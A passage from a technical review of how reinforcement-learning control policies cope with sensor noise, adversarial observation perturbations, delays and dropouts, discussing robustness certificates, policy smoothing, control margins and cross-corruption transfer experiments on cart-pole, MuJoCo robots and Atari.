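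A certificate gives a lower bound. In the 2020 paper, it is a proof that no permitted error can change a particular action. The method calculates limits on the network's outputs for all permitted readings at once. If the preferred action has the highest value for all of these readings, the adversary cannot change the action at that step. In a game without randomness, an adversary that cannot change any action along the clean path cannot change the return either. A single uncertified action breaks this argument, because changing it could lead to states that the clean path never visits.

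In the same paper, an error of one brightness level in 255 per pixel lowered an ordinary DQN's score in the Atari game Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. A version trained for smoothness with PGD still scored 21 under attack, yet the certification method could not certify any of its actions. This policy may be robust, but the 21 is only an upper bound on its worst-case score, not a guarantee. Other methods obtain certificates by deliberately adding Gaussian noise to the readings, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks lower bounds on performance.

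### Errors tied from one step to the next

The adversaries so far can reverse every error from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, consider this unrealistic and compare it to a wind that blows hard from one side and, a moment later, just as hard from the other. They add a second limit. If p(t) is the error at step t, then

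|p(t)| ≤ ε and |p(t+1) − p(t)| ≤ ε̄,

where ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second limit has no effect.

For the line-following robot, limiting the change in error to 2 centimetres per step doesn't affect the controllers that correct a tenth, half or all of the distance, because their worst error is constant. The limit does help the overcorrecting robot, because it prevents the rapid reversals that threw it 30 centimetres off the line. The worst remaining error takes it only 12 centimetres off. Like the slow waves on cart-pole, a coupled attack mainly tests how a policy copes with lasting errors.

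In theory, the extra limit cannot strengthen a perfect adversary, since every coupled attack is also an ordinary one. But when Liang and colleagues attacked policies trained with WocaR-PPO, an established robust training method, the attack did the most damage at ε̄ = 0.02 and less when they loosened the limit. The adversaries with more freedom must therefore have missed attacks that were open to them. Liang and colleagues suggest this happens because the extra limit leaves fewer errors to search through. Scores under ordinary learned adversaries can thus be too high even when the evaluator trains a new adversary for each policy.

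The paper's own method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of policies and adversaries and trains each new one against a mixture of its existing opponents. Under attacks that tie each error in the readings to earlier errors, GRAD's average return over five robots was 45% higher than the best alternative's. In a variant that ties each error to the average of the last ten, GRAD scored 2,736 on a humanoid, compared with 2,017 for WocaR-PPO and 1,573 for a method that alternates between training the policy and the adversary.

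Part of this advantage may arise because GRAD, unlike WocaR-PPO, had trained against coupled attacks. GRAD also trained for at least twice as many steps as the methods with alternating training. All the attacks on readings used PA-AD, which Liang and colleagues considered the strongest available, but a later comparison by Li and colleagues found a far more harmful attack on Hopper.

### Would a real sensor ever behave like this?

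The usual objection to adversarial tests is that no sensor fault would produce the worst possible error for the policy and the true state 50 times a second. A human attacker is not much more plausible. Someone who can rewrite every joint reading of a robot has little reason to limit the changes to 5% of each reading's normal spread, unless a monitoring program would detect larger ones. Preparing for such an attacker also hurts performance when there is no attack, as the low clean returns of the adversarially trained policies show.

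Adversarial tests can be useful even if no real adversary exists. The 2020 paper uses the adversary to represent the worst error a sensor could make, such as a satellite-navigation error that sends a car into a wall. If a policy's return is at least 3,000 against every adversary with budget ε, its average return is at least 3,000 under any corruption that stays within ε. This covers random noise, a constant bias, slow drift and faults nobody has thought of. It also covers errors that depend on earlier readings, provided the adversary knows everything the policy remembers.

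This argument depends on knowing the true worst case, which a score under attack does not establish. If the return is 3,000 under the strongest attack an evaluator tried, the worst case may still be 500, and a particular drift could lower the return to 1,000. Without a certificate, the argument justifies searching hard for harmful errors but does not guarantee a minimum return.

It also covers only errors within the budget, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit. A 500-step cart-pole episode contains 2,000 separate errors. All of them stay within the budget in fewer than 1% of episodes if ε is three times the standard deviation, and in about 88% if ε is four times the standard deviation.

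Sensor dropouts usually cause errors far larger than typical adversarial budgets allow. If rescaled readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing a reading with zero causes an error larger than the Walker2d budget of 0.05 about 96% of the time, and larger than the Ant budget of 0.15 about 88% of the time. Even a one-step delay can exceed a budget of 1°, because a pole turning at 1 radian per second moves 1.15° in that step. Changes to a whole image can also exceed a pixel budget of one brightness level. Adversarially trained policies may still be sensitive to new kinds of change, as Liang and colleagues note, citing Korkmaz (2021).

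Raising ε until it covers these faults does not work, because the budget limits the size of each error but not the number of steps with errors. A short dropout causes large errors for only a few steps. In cart-pole, a budget large enough for any dropout would let the adversary report a motionless, upright pole at every step. Every policy would then receive no information and fail, including those that easily survive a real dropout of two steps.

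An evaluator can search for the worst dropout directly by letting the adversary blank the readings for, say, five steps per episode and choose only when. According to earlier work that *ARB4WM* reviews, attacks on a few selected steps can still do lasting damage. In cart-pole, such an adversary would blank the readings when the pole was already falling.

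## Does robustness to one corruption imply robustness to another in theory?

Robustness to one corruption does not imply robustness to another, and a system with a single state variable is enough to prove it. The example below is an original calculation, not a published experiment. Let x be the system's distance from a target. If nothing acts on the system, x grows by 20% per step. A controller without memory subtracts k times the reading:

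x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k·o(t).

When the reading is correct, each step multiplies x by 1.2 − k. A gentle controller with k = 0.5 leaves 70% of the distance after each step, while a sharp controller with k = 1.2 removes all of it in one step.

### Two controllers, five tests

**Gaussian noise.** With white noise of standard deviation σ on the readings, the same calculation as for the line-following robot gives the state a long-run variance of

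V = k²σ² / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

This gives 0.49σ² for the gentle controller and 1.44σ² for the sharp one. The sharp controller reacts fully to every error, while the gentle one lets some errors cancel.

**A bounded adversary.** Suppose an adversary may shift each reading by up to ε. If M is the largest distance it can force, then M = |1.2 − k|·M + kε, so

M = kε / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

The limit is 1.67ε for the gentle controller and 1.2ε for the sharp one. The adversary can reach either limit by holding the error constant. A miscalibrated sensor with a constant offset of the same size would have the same effect, so a bias test also favours the sharp controller.

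**Delay.** If readings arrive one step late, the state follows x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − k·x(t−1). With both controllers the state then oscillates, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k at each step. This factor is 0.71 for the gentle controller, so the swings die out, and 1.10 for the sharp controller, so they grow without limit. The gentle controller also remains stable with a delay of two steps, although the swings then shrink by only about 3% per step. With a delay of three steps, they grow by 6% per step.

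**Lost readings replaced by zero.** A reading of zero produces no correction, so x grows by 20%. If each reading goes missing independently with probability ℓ, each step multiplies the average squared distance by

(1 − ℓ)·(1.2 − k)² + ℓ·1.2².

This number stays below 1 for loss probabilities up to 0.54 with the gentle controller and 0.69 with the sharp one. The sharp controller's limit equals 1/1.2², the threshold from Sinopoli and colleagues' work on missing readings.

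If each lost reading is replaced by the last one received, the limits become 0.52 for the gentle controller and 0.25 for the sharp one. After a correct reading, the sharp controller brings the state exactly to zero. If the next reading is missing, it repeats the same large correction and pushes the state to the other side of zero.

| Test | Measure | Gentle (k = 0.5) | Sharp (k = 1.2) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
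| White Gaussian noise | Variance of the state | 0.49σ² | 1.44σ² | Gentle |
| Bounded adversary | Largest distance from the target | 1.67ε | 1.20ε | Sharp |
| Observation delay | Longest delay survived | 2 steps | None | Gentle |
| Lost readings become zero | Tolerable loss probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | Sharp |
| Lost readings keep the last value | Tolerable loss probability | 0.52 | 0.25 | Gentle |

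So neither controller is more robust in general. The two dropout tests even disagree with each other, although they remove the same readings.

Tuning a controller against one corruption can make it worse under another. Setting k to about 0.37 minimises the variance under noise, lowering it to 0.44σ², but raises the largest error an adversary can force to 2.2ε. Setting k to 1.2 minimises this largest error, but the controller then fails with one step of delay.

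Some pairs of controllers rank the same way under every corruption. A controller with k = 1.8 overcorrects, and it does worse than the sharp controller under noise, attack and both kinds of dropout. It also fails with one step of delay, and its swings grow faster than the sharp controller's. Whether two tests agree therefore depends partly on which controllers the evaluator compares. Two tests may agree about a few badly tuned controllers and still disagree about which controller is best.

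### Average gain, worst-case gain and delay margin

The rankings differ because the tests measure different properties of the loop. An error in one reading moves the gentle controller's state by 0.5 times the error at the next step, then by 0.35 times, 0.245 times and so on. With the sharp controller, the error moves the state by 1.2 times its size for one step and then has no further effect. Call the sizes of these effects h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on. For any stable linear loop,

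average gain = √( h(1)² + h(2)² + h(3)² + … ),

worst-case gain = h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + …

The typical deviation under white noise is the average gain times σ, and the largest deviation an adversary can force is the worst-case gain times ε. The average gain is computed from squared effects, and squaring makes small effects nearly negligible. A long tail of small effects therefore adds little to the average gain but can add a lot to the worst-case gain.

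The worst-case gain is never smaller than the average gain, so a linear loop that resists every adversary with budget ε also resists white noise with σ = ε. The reverse does not hold. For the slowest line-following robot, white noise largely cancelled out, but a constant error moved the robot by the full size of the error.

A noise test can give an upper bound on the worst-case gain if the evaluator also knows how long the effects of an error last. If the effects disappear after m steps, the worst-case gain is at most √m times the average gain. For the sharp controller, m is 1, so the two gains are equal.

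Neither gain determines the delay margin, the extra delay at which oscillations stop dying out. The two loops have similar phase margins, 55° for the gentle controller and 49° for the sharp one. But the critical oscillation takes 14.9 steps per cycle with the gentle controller and only 5.5 with the sharp one, so their delay margins are 2.3 and 0.75 steps.

Noise also differs from delay and dropout in that its size does not depend on the state. Doubling σ doubles the typical deviation in a stable linear loop, but no amount of noise makes the loop unstable. A one-step delay causes an error of x(t−1) − x(t), and a zero reading causes an error of −x(t). Both errors grow with the system's movements, so they can cause larger movements and grow further. An evaluator could therefore test the sharp controller at every noise level and find no sign that one step of delay would destabilise it.

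A neural-network policy has no fixed gain, because its response to an error depends on the state. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measures how fast two nearly identical episodes drift apart. If the gap between them changes in proportion to e^(λt), λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the gentle controller, λ is ln 0.7, or about −0.36, so the gap closes. If λ is positive, the gap grows until it is as large as the system's normal movements.

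They trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 on seven simulated tasks. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, which involved moving a point and controlling a cart-pole. All three algorithms had positive exponents on the four tasks with a two-legged walker or runner. When no policy acted, the exponent was zero, so the policies had caused the sensitivity.

In one test, SAC controlled the walker from starting positions whose torso angles differed by at most a thousandth of a degree. The episodes diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied significantly even though the policy did well on average. But sensitivity does not always lower the total reward. DreamerV3 had a positive Lyapunov exponent when balancing the cart-pole and still earned high rewards, because the pole kept moving within a high-reward region. These experiments changed the state rather than the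 sensor reading, but a wrong reading has a similar effect once it changes an action.

### A controller can be optimal under noise and barely stable

Control engineers have known since the 1970s that designing for Gaussian noise does not ensure robustness to other errors. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, Gaussian noise affects both the system and its sensors, and the controller must minimise an average cost based on squared deviations and squared effort. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to get the action.

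If the sensors report the full state without noise, the optimal controller needs no filter and has a phase margin of at least 60°. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed once the loop includes a filter.

The proof is an example with two state variables and one sensor. Suppose the motor responds m times as strongly as the controller assumes. The loop becomes unstable if m exceeds

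1 + 1/(d·f), where d = 2 + √(4 + W) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here W is the strength of the noise acting on the system, and q is the weight of deviations in the cost. Even when both are close to zero, d·f is about 16, so a motor 6.25% stronger than assumed is enough to destabilise the loop. When both are 1,000, an error of less than 0.1% is enough. The controller is optimal for its noise in every case, but increasing W or q can make its margin arbitrarily small.

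Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that reinforcement learning can produce the same poor margins. They used a version of Doyle's system with 0.1-second time steps and a policy that had four adjustable parameters and a memory of two numbers. Training started from 30,000 random parameter settings and updated each one 100 times, using only the average reward and its gradient. To save time, they calculated both quantities exactly instead of estimating them from simulated episodes, so the poor margins did not result from too little data.

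The best policy's cost was 8.3% above the theoretical minimum, so it would do very well in a test with the noise it was trained for. But it became unstable if its actions were about 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than intended. Its phase margin was 0.33°, so an added delay of about a thousandth of an oscillation cycle would also destabilise it.

In this example, training with stronger noise on the system makes the margins smaller. Venkataraman and Seiler explain this by the same distinction between errors that enter from outside and errors inside the loop. To widen the margins, they instead multiplied the policy's actions during training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, with b up to 0.4. Larger values of b gave wider margins but higher costs under the original noise.

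They measured robustness by the disk margin. A loop with a disk margin of 1.3 stays stable if the strength of its response changes by any factor between 1/1.3 and 1.3, and it also tolerates some combinations of changed strength and added lag.

Their other example was a simplified flexible aircraft. In 25 training runs without random factors, the policies' costs were between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with a minimum of 0.0072. The disk margins ranged from 1.013 to 1.31, so policies with nearly the same average cost under noise had guaranteed tolerances ranging from 1.3% to 31%. Random factors in training again widened the margins.

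Both examples are small linear systems, and Venkataraman and Seiler leave the theory behind their remedy to future work. Still, their method suggests an easy test. In a linear loop with one sensor and one motor, multiplying the reading by a constant has the same effect on stability as multiplying the action by it. An evaluator can therefore multiply the readings by a fixed factor, such as 1.05 or 0.95, for a whole episode. This would reveal the fragility of a policy like the one trained on Doyle's system, which would remain stable under white noise on the readings.

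### A link between noise and attacks

There is a closer link between Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations when a policy chooses from a list of actions. A decision boundary separates the readings that lead to one action from those that lead to another. Suppose the boundary is flat and the true reading is at a distance D from it. White noise with standard deviation σ on each component then changes the action with probability

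μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. So the rate at which noise changes the action determines exactly how far an adversary has to move the reading. In an example from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time. The boundary is then 0.23 away.

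This distance can be much shorter than the noise itself. For a reading of d numbers, the noise has a typical length of σ√d, but only its component towards the boundary matters, and that component has a standard deviation of σ. An attack of the same length therefore moves the reading about √d times further towards the boundary. This factor is 2 for cart-pole, where a reading has four numbers, and 168 for the many Atari policies that receive four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

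Suppose an evaluator adds noise to one such set of images 10,000 times and the action never changes. With 95% confidence, the true rate of changes is below 0.03%, so the boundary, if it is flat, is at least 3.4σ away. The noise vectors were about 168σ long, but the test can't rule out an attack only 4σ long.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d relation to slightly curved boundaries. They also considered an adversary that can only combine m randomly chosen directions. It needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest successful one. If m is 1% of d, that factor is 10, compared with 168 for white noise. A corruption can therefore be mostly random and still come much closer to the worst case than white noise does.

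Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to the flat-boundary prediction, even though real networks do not have flat boundaries. They measured the noise level at which each classifier had a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. One handwritten-digit classifier was an exception, because adversarial training made it resist small attacks without improving its accuracy under noise.

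Part of the relation holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy readings are within a distance −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors under noise therefore imply that small attacks on noisy readings exist. A low error rate under noise is much weaker evidence that the clean reading is far from an error, because a curved boundary may come closer to it than a flat one with the same error rate.

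Ford and colleagues also tested several defences that earlier work had shown to be ineffective. These defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the attacks' search for errors, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test can therefore help catch a misleadingly good adversarial score. If a policy seems to resist attacks but performs no better than before under noise, the attack may be failing to find the policy's errors.

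The relation does not extend to every image corruption. Training with noise and training with attacks both made classifiers less accurate under fog and reduced contrast. On the most severe contrast test, the adversarially trained classifier was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Reducing contrast changes all pixel values together, by more than a small attack budget allows.

The relation also covers only one decision, whereas a policy in closed loop makes many. Changing the action may be harmless when the pole is nearly upright and serious when it is falling. Noise changes actions at random moments, but an adversary can save its budget for moments when a change does the most harm. Two policies whose actions change equally often under noise can therefore lose very different amounts of return under attack.

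### Certificates from added noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned the link between noise and attacks into a guarantee for whole episodes. In policy smoothing, the policy deliberately adds fresh Gaussian noise to every reading before it chooses an action. The adversary has a single budget B for the episode and can divide it among the steps as it likes:

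√( |δ(1)|² + |δ(2)|² + … + |δ(T)|² ) ≤ B,

where |δ(t)| is the length of the error at step t. Suppose the smoothed policy reaches some target return with probability p when there is no attack. Under any such attack, it still reaches the target with a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

For a policy that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack, the guarantee is 91% at B = σ, 63% at B = 2σ and 25% at B = 3σ.

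This is the same flat-boundary relation, applied to all the noise in an episode at once. The proof is harder than for a single image because the adversary can infer the earlier noise from the policy's actions and adapt its next errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting gives the adversary no advantage in the worst possible environment, where it can do just as much damage by spending its whole budget on one component of the first reading.

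Unlike the certificates described earlier, this one doesn't require every action to stay the same, but its budget covers the whole episode. If the adversary spreads a budget of B = σ evenly over 200 steps, the error at each step can be only 0.07σ.

To guarantee an average return, Kumar and colleagues estimate the probability of reaching each possible return and apply the formula to every estimate. They also lower each estimated probability to allow for sampling error, by about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. Even a policy that scored a perfect 200 on cart-pole in every episode would have a guaranteed average of only about 177 at B = σ and 117 at B = 2σ.

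In experiments on cart-pole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than an ordinary policy's return under attack. The smoothed policies' returns under attack were much higher than their guaranteed returns. As with any attack, this may be because the guarantee was too conservative or because the attack was too weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 points. The certificate allows for environments where one early error affects all later rewards, but each point in Pong depends only slightly on the one before. An attack on the average score therefore needs a larger budget as the game gets longer, while the amount of noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

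An ordinary Gaussian noise test produces the data needed to compute the certificate, because running a policy on noisy readings is the same as running its smoothed version on clean ones. The certificate covers only the smoothed version, so it doesn't apply if the engineers deploy the policy without the added noise, even though the policy may earn a higher return that way when it isn't attacked.

The certificate is also of little use for delay. A late reading counts as an attack, since the adversary may choose its errors based on earlier states, but the errors are too large for a useful guarantee. In standard cart-pole, each push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.20 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. A one-step delay hides both changes, so the error has a length of about 0.35 at every step and about 5 over 200 steps. The strongest smoothing noise that Kumar and colleagues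 tried on cart-pole was 0.8, which makes B/σ about 6. The guaranteed return is then less than a single step, even for a policy that has a perfect record and may cope well with the delay.

The same problem arises with most dropouts. If the pixels of an 84-by-84 image have a typical brightness of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, turning the image black causes an error of length 25. To bring B/σ down to 1 for that one lost image, the smoothing noise on every pixel would have to be 25 times the full brightness range. The error is smaller if a cart-pole policy loses a few readings while the pole is almost still, because the true readings are already close to zero. The certificate doesn't cover action delays, since they leave the readings unchanged.

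Later methods have similar limits. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, describes this kind of smoothing as giving guarantees against additive perturbations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on the bound from Kumar and colleagues. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* replaces the average return with a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes, but still assumes a bounded change to the readings.

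An evaluator can, however, combine a certificate with a delay or dropout test. The theorem does not require the next state to depend only on the present one, so the evaluator can run the smoothed policy with a two-step delay and measure p. The resulting certificate covers attacks on top of the delay. The evaluator needs a new set of episodes for every delay and every pattern of missing readings that the policy might face.

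## Does robustness to one corruption predict robustness to another in experiments?

Robustness to one corruption sometimes carries over to another, but not reliably. In one cart-pole study, policies trained under one corruption kept most of their return under three others. In Atari games, however, training against an adversary made policies more sensitive to changes in brightness. There is less evidence on whether tests with different corruptions rank policies in the same order, but it suggests that two tests can rank the same policy worst and different policies best.

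### Four corruptions on cart-pole

Yang and colleagues trained cart-pole policies under one of four corruptions and then tested each policy under all four. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, adversarial perturbations, blackouts (all four readings become zero) and frozen readings. In both training and testing, each reading had a 20% chance of corruption. The scores are averages over 20 runs, and a policy solved the task if it scored at least 195 out of 200.

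They did this with a plain DQN and with their own method, the causal inference Q-network (CIQ). CIQ estimates whether a reading is corrupted and uses that estimate to select which of two sub-networks chooses the action. It receives the correct label for every reading during training, but has to rely on its own estimates in testing.

The first table gives the scores of the plain DQN.

| DQN trained on | Tested on Gaussian noise | Tested on adversarial perturbations | Tested on blackouts | Tested on frozen readings |
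|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.4 | 38.4 | 43.7 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 53.2 | 42.5 | 35.3 | 44.2 |
| Blackouts | 46.2 | 27.4 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| Frozen readings | 62.3 | 26.2 | 45.9 | 62.1 |

The second gives the scores of CIQ.

| CIQ trained on | Tested on Gaussian noise | Tested on adversarial perturbations | Tested on blackouts | Tested on frozen readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
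| Gaussian noise | 195.1 | 165.2 | 158.2 | 167.8 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 162.8 | 195.0 | 152.4 | 162.5 |
| Blackouts | 131.3 | 121.1 | 195.3 | 145.7 |
| Frozen readings | 161.6 | 135.8 | 147.1 | 195.2 |

CIQ solved the task under every corruption it had trained on, scoring about 195, and scored between 121 and 168 under the others. Training stopped once a policy reached the target, so the scores of about 195 don't show which corruption was easiest to learn.

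Averaged over the three corruptions it had not been trained on, CIQ scored 163.7 after training on Gaussian noise, 159.2 after adversarial perturbations, 148.2 after frozen readings and 132.7 after blackouts. Gaussian noise transferred best, but its lead over adversarial perturbations is small compared with the variation between runs. When policies trained on Gaussian noise faced adversarial perturbations, 12 of the 20 runs reached the target. The average was 165.2, so the other eight must have averaged between 113 and 121. The standard deviation was therefore at least 36 points, and the standard error of the average at least 8. If the other scores vary as much, the 4.5-point lead over adversarial perturbations could easily be due to chance, while the 31-point lead over blackouts is probably real.

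By the same calculation, most of these runs transferred completely and the rest lost about two fifths of the possible return, so the average of 165 is not a typical result. An engineer who trains a single policy on Gaussian noise could get either outcome.

Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training transferred slightly less well to blackouts and frozen readings than Gaussian training did. They connect this with earlier findings that adversarial training can harm generalisation. But the differences are only 5 or 6 points, so they may not need an explanation.

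More seriously, the tables include no policy trained on clean readings, so we can't tell how much any of the training helped. The choice of training corruption still mattered, since under adversarial perturbations Gaussian training gave 165.2 and blackout training only 121.1.

### Why the plain DQN results are harder to interpret

The plain DQN did poorly even under the corruptions it had trained on, scoring between 42.5 and 85.7. Missing information cannot fully explain these low scores. The cart-pole's state changes little in a single step, so a one-step-old frozen reading is nearly correct, yet the DQN trained and tested on frozen readings scored only 62.1. The corruption probably made learning harder. A policy that never learned to handle the corruption it trained on has little robustness to transfer, so its low scores under other corruptions are weak evidence against transfer in general.

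For the plain DQN, training with Gaussian noise had no advantage. Average scores on the three unfamiliar corruptions were 44.7 after training with Gaussian noise, 44.2 with adversarial perturbations, 44.8 with frozen readings and 41.3 with blackouts. The best way to prepare for unfamiliar corruptions may therefore depend on the learning method.

Blackouts stand out in both tables. The DQN trained on blackouts scored 85.7 under them, while the other three DQNs scored between 35 and 46. A policy can easily handle a reading of four zeros once it has learned that the reading carries no information, but it can't learn this from noisy or frozen readings.

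### Detecting a corrupted reading

CIQ correctly classified readings as clean or corrupted 100% of the time in the blackout experiment, 98.2% with Gaussian noise, 95.7% with adversarial perturbations and 90.8% with frozen readings. For comparison, a detector that labeled every reading clean would be right 80% of the time. With frozen readings, CIQ may have missed almost half of the corrupted ones, but it still solved the task, probably because acting on a reading that is one step old does little harm.

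Yang and colleagues give these rates only for policies tested on the corruption they had trained on. Rates for unfamiliar corruptions would help explain the transfer scores. A network trained on blackouts may learn to look for exact zeros, and would then treat a noisy reading as clean. This could be why training on blackouts was the worst preparation for the other corruptions.

Detecting a corruption accurately doesn't by itself make a policy robust, though. Yang and colleagues also gave a DQN the output of a separate classifier, which recognised Gaussian noise as accurately as CIQ did (98.3%). This DQN scored 147.7 under the noise, compared with 195.1 for CIQ. Across all their tasks and corruptions, the correlation between detection accuracy and return was only 0.11.

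### Mixed corruptions and bursts

The mixed-corruption experiment described at the beginning of the report used an extended CIQ that also estimates the type of corruption. After training on only one type, this version scored about 100 when both types could occur, well below its score under either type alone.

This is surprising, because Yang and colleagues' formula applies only one of the two corruptions to a reading at a time. If the overall rate stayed at 20%, we would expect the score to fall between the scores under each type alone. Yang and colleagues do not explain the result. If it is correct, an evaluator cannot predict the return under a mixture by averaging the returns under each corruption. The combined benchmark of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues led to a similar conclusion, although in that benchmark several disturbances could affect the same step.

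Another test kept the noise Gaussian but changed its timing. CIQ trained with independent corruption of 20% of readings, then faced noise that came in bursts. A corrupted reading had a 55% chance of being followed by another, so bursts averaged 2.2 steps, and 10% of all readings were corrupted in the long run. CIQ scored 195.0 and the plain DQN 112.3. CIQ therefore coped with somewhat longer bursts, but the test was easier in one respect because it halved the share of corrupted readings.

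### What the cart-pole tables leave open

The scores in the tables measure transfer between four kinds of brief error. Each corruption occurs independently at each step with a probability of 20%, so the average interruption lasts 1.25 steps. The policies receive the last four readings, and all four are corrupted only 0.16% of the time. A policy that discounts any reading that doesn't fit with the others would do well against noise, blackouts and many adversarial perturbations. Much of the transfer may come from this one strategy, which would not help against a constant bias, a long outage or a delay.

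When Yang and colleagues removed the true labels from CIQ's training, its score at a 20% corruption rate fell from 195.1 to 135.1. A simulator can provide these labels because it creates the corruption, but recordings from a physical robot usually don't include them. The adversarial perturbations came from FGSM, which is a one-step attack. An attack that plans ahead might have done much more damage. Cart-pole is also a small task with only two actions.

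The tables provide evidence on whether robustness transfers between corruptions, but not on whether different tests rank policies in the same order. In each test, the policy trained on that corruption ranked first, so an evaluator who compared the four CIQ policies using one test would select the one trained for it. This does not show how the tests would rank policies trained on none of the four corruptions. CIQ beat the plain DQN in all 16 combinations, but the difference was so large that almost any test would reveal it.

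### Earlier results from image classification

Kang, Sun and colleagues had already studied transfer between corruptions in image classifiers in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They trained classifiers on 100 categories of photographs and tested each one against 32 attacks, which covered five types of adversarial change at several strengths. Three types change pixel values, with a limit on either the largest change, the overall length of the change or the sum of all changes. The fourth alters the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store an image, and the fifth bends the image as if it were on a rubber sheet.

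Training against strong bending made the classifiers more accurate on strongly bent images but less accurate under every other type of attack, so robustness to one adversary can reduce robustness to another. Kang and colleagues could detect this only because they tried a range of strengths. They also found that one type of training can protect more broadly than another. Compared with training on attacks that limit the largest change, training with a limit on the overall length gave slightly less protection against those attacks but more against all the others.

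These results show that poor transfer can arise in the network itself, before its actions affect later readings, but they do not include the effects of a closed loop.

### Adversarially trained Atari policies under ordinary image changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, studied transfer in a closed loop and, unlike the cart-pole tables, compared policies with ordinary training to policies trained to resist adversarial perturbations. All were versions of DQN that learned Atari games from the screen. One robust version, SA-DDQN, uses a smoothness penalty from Zhang et al. (2020). The other, RADIAL, calculates limits on the network's value estimates under attack and penalises overlap between the best action's range and the ranges of the other actions.

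The tests altered the screen's brightness and contrast, added compression artefacts, blurred the image, or shifted, rotated or tilted it. Each change is the same for every policy. Shifting or rotating the screen also resembles the effect of a misaligned camera, because the error lasts for the whole episode.

Even small changes greatly lowered the scores of ordinary policies. In the game BankHeist, shifting the screen by one pixel in each direction cut the policy's score by 98.5% of the difference between its clean score and the game's minimum. An established attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the policy's action, cut it by 98.2%. Shifting or rotating the screen requires no knowledge of the policy.

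The table compares the three types of training in BankHeist. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the minimum.

| Change to the screen | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Tilted perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
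| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Adversarial training does not look harmful at these settings. Most of the changes are so severe that every policy fails, so they cannot reveal differences between policies. The one large difference favours SA-DDQN, which was almost unaffected by blur. In Pong, blur also did less damage to the two robust versions (0.805 and 0.901) than to the ordinary policy (1.000).

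Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary policies are more robust comes from other tests, in which the strength of each change varied. When the brightness setting was between 3.1 and 20, an adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its score, while the ordinary policy lost very little. This is clear evidence of negative transfer, at least for brightness. If the setting is on the usual scale from 0 to 255, these changes are larger than the budget of one brightness level that Zhang and colleagues used for Pong, so the adversarially trained policy had no guarantee against them. That would not explain why it did worse than the ordinary policy.

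Korkmaz attributes the difference to the level of detail that each change affects. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas brightness affects the whole image, so training against adversarial perturbations can leave a policy more vulnerable to brightness changes. This would fit SA-DDQN's success under blur, which removes fine detail. But the explanation is incomplete, because RADIAL was also trained against adversarial perturbations and lost 98.5% of its score under the same blur.

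The findings resemble those of Ford and colleagues, whose adversarially trained image classifier lost accuracy when they reduced the contrast. The difference between the table and the varying-strength tests may be the most useful part for an evaluator, because the table alone suggests that adversarial training is harmless or even helpful, while the brightness tests suggest that it is harmful.

### Do two attacks rank algorithms in the same order?

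Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, provide evidence on rank agreement. They compared trained policies from PPO, SAC, TD3 and the older DDPG and TRPO on five simulated robots. None of the policies had trained on corrupted readings or actions. Each result is an average over six random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

The experiments used two groups of attacks. Black-box attacks follow simple rules and need no access to the policy's network. Some change each reading by a percentage of its value, either away from zero, toward zero or at random. White-box attacks use the network's gradients. Two of these, FGSM and PGD, alter the readings, and a third, MAS, alters the actions.

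Under the black-box attacks, SAC and TD3 lost the smallest share of their reward. DDPG lost the most overall, but TRPO was the most vulnerable when results from the four-legged Ant robot were excluded. Under white-box attacks on the readings, most algorithms lost similar amounts. DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive, although TD3 had been one of the most robust under the black-box attacks.

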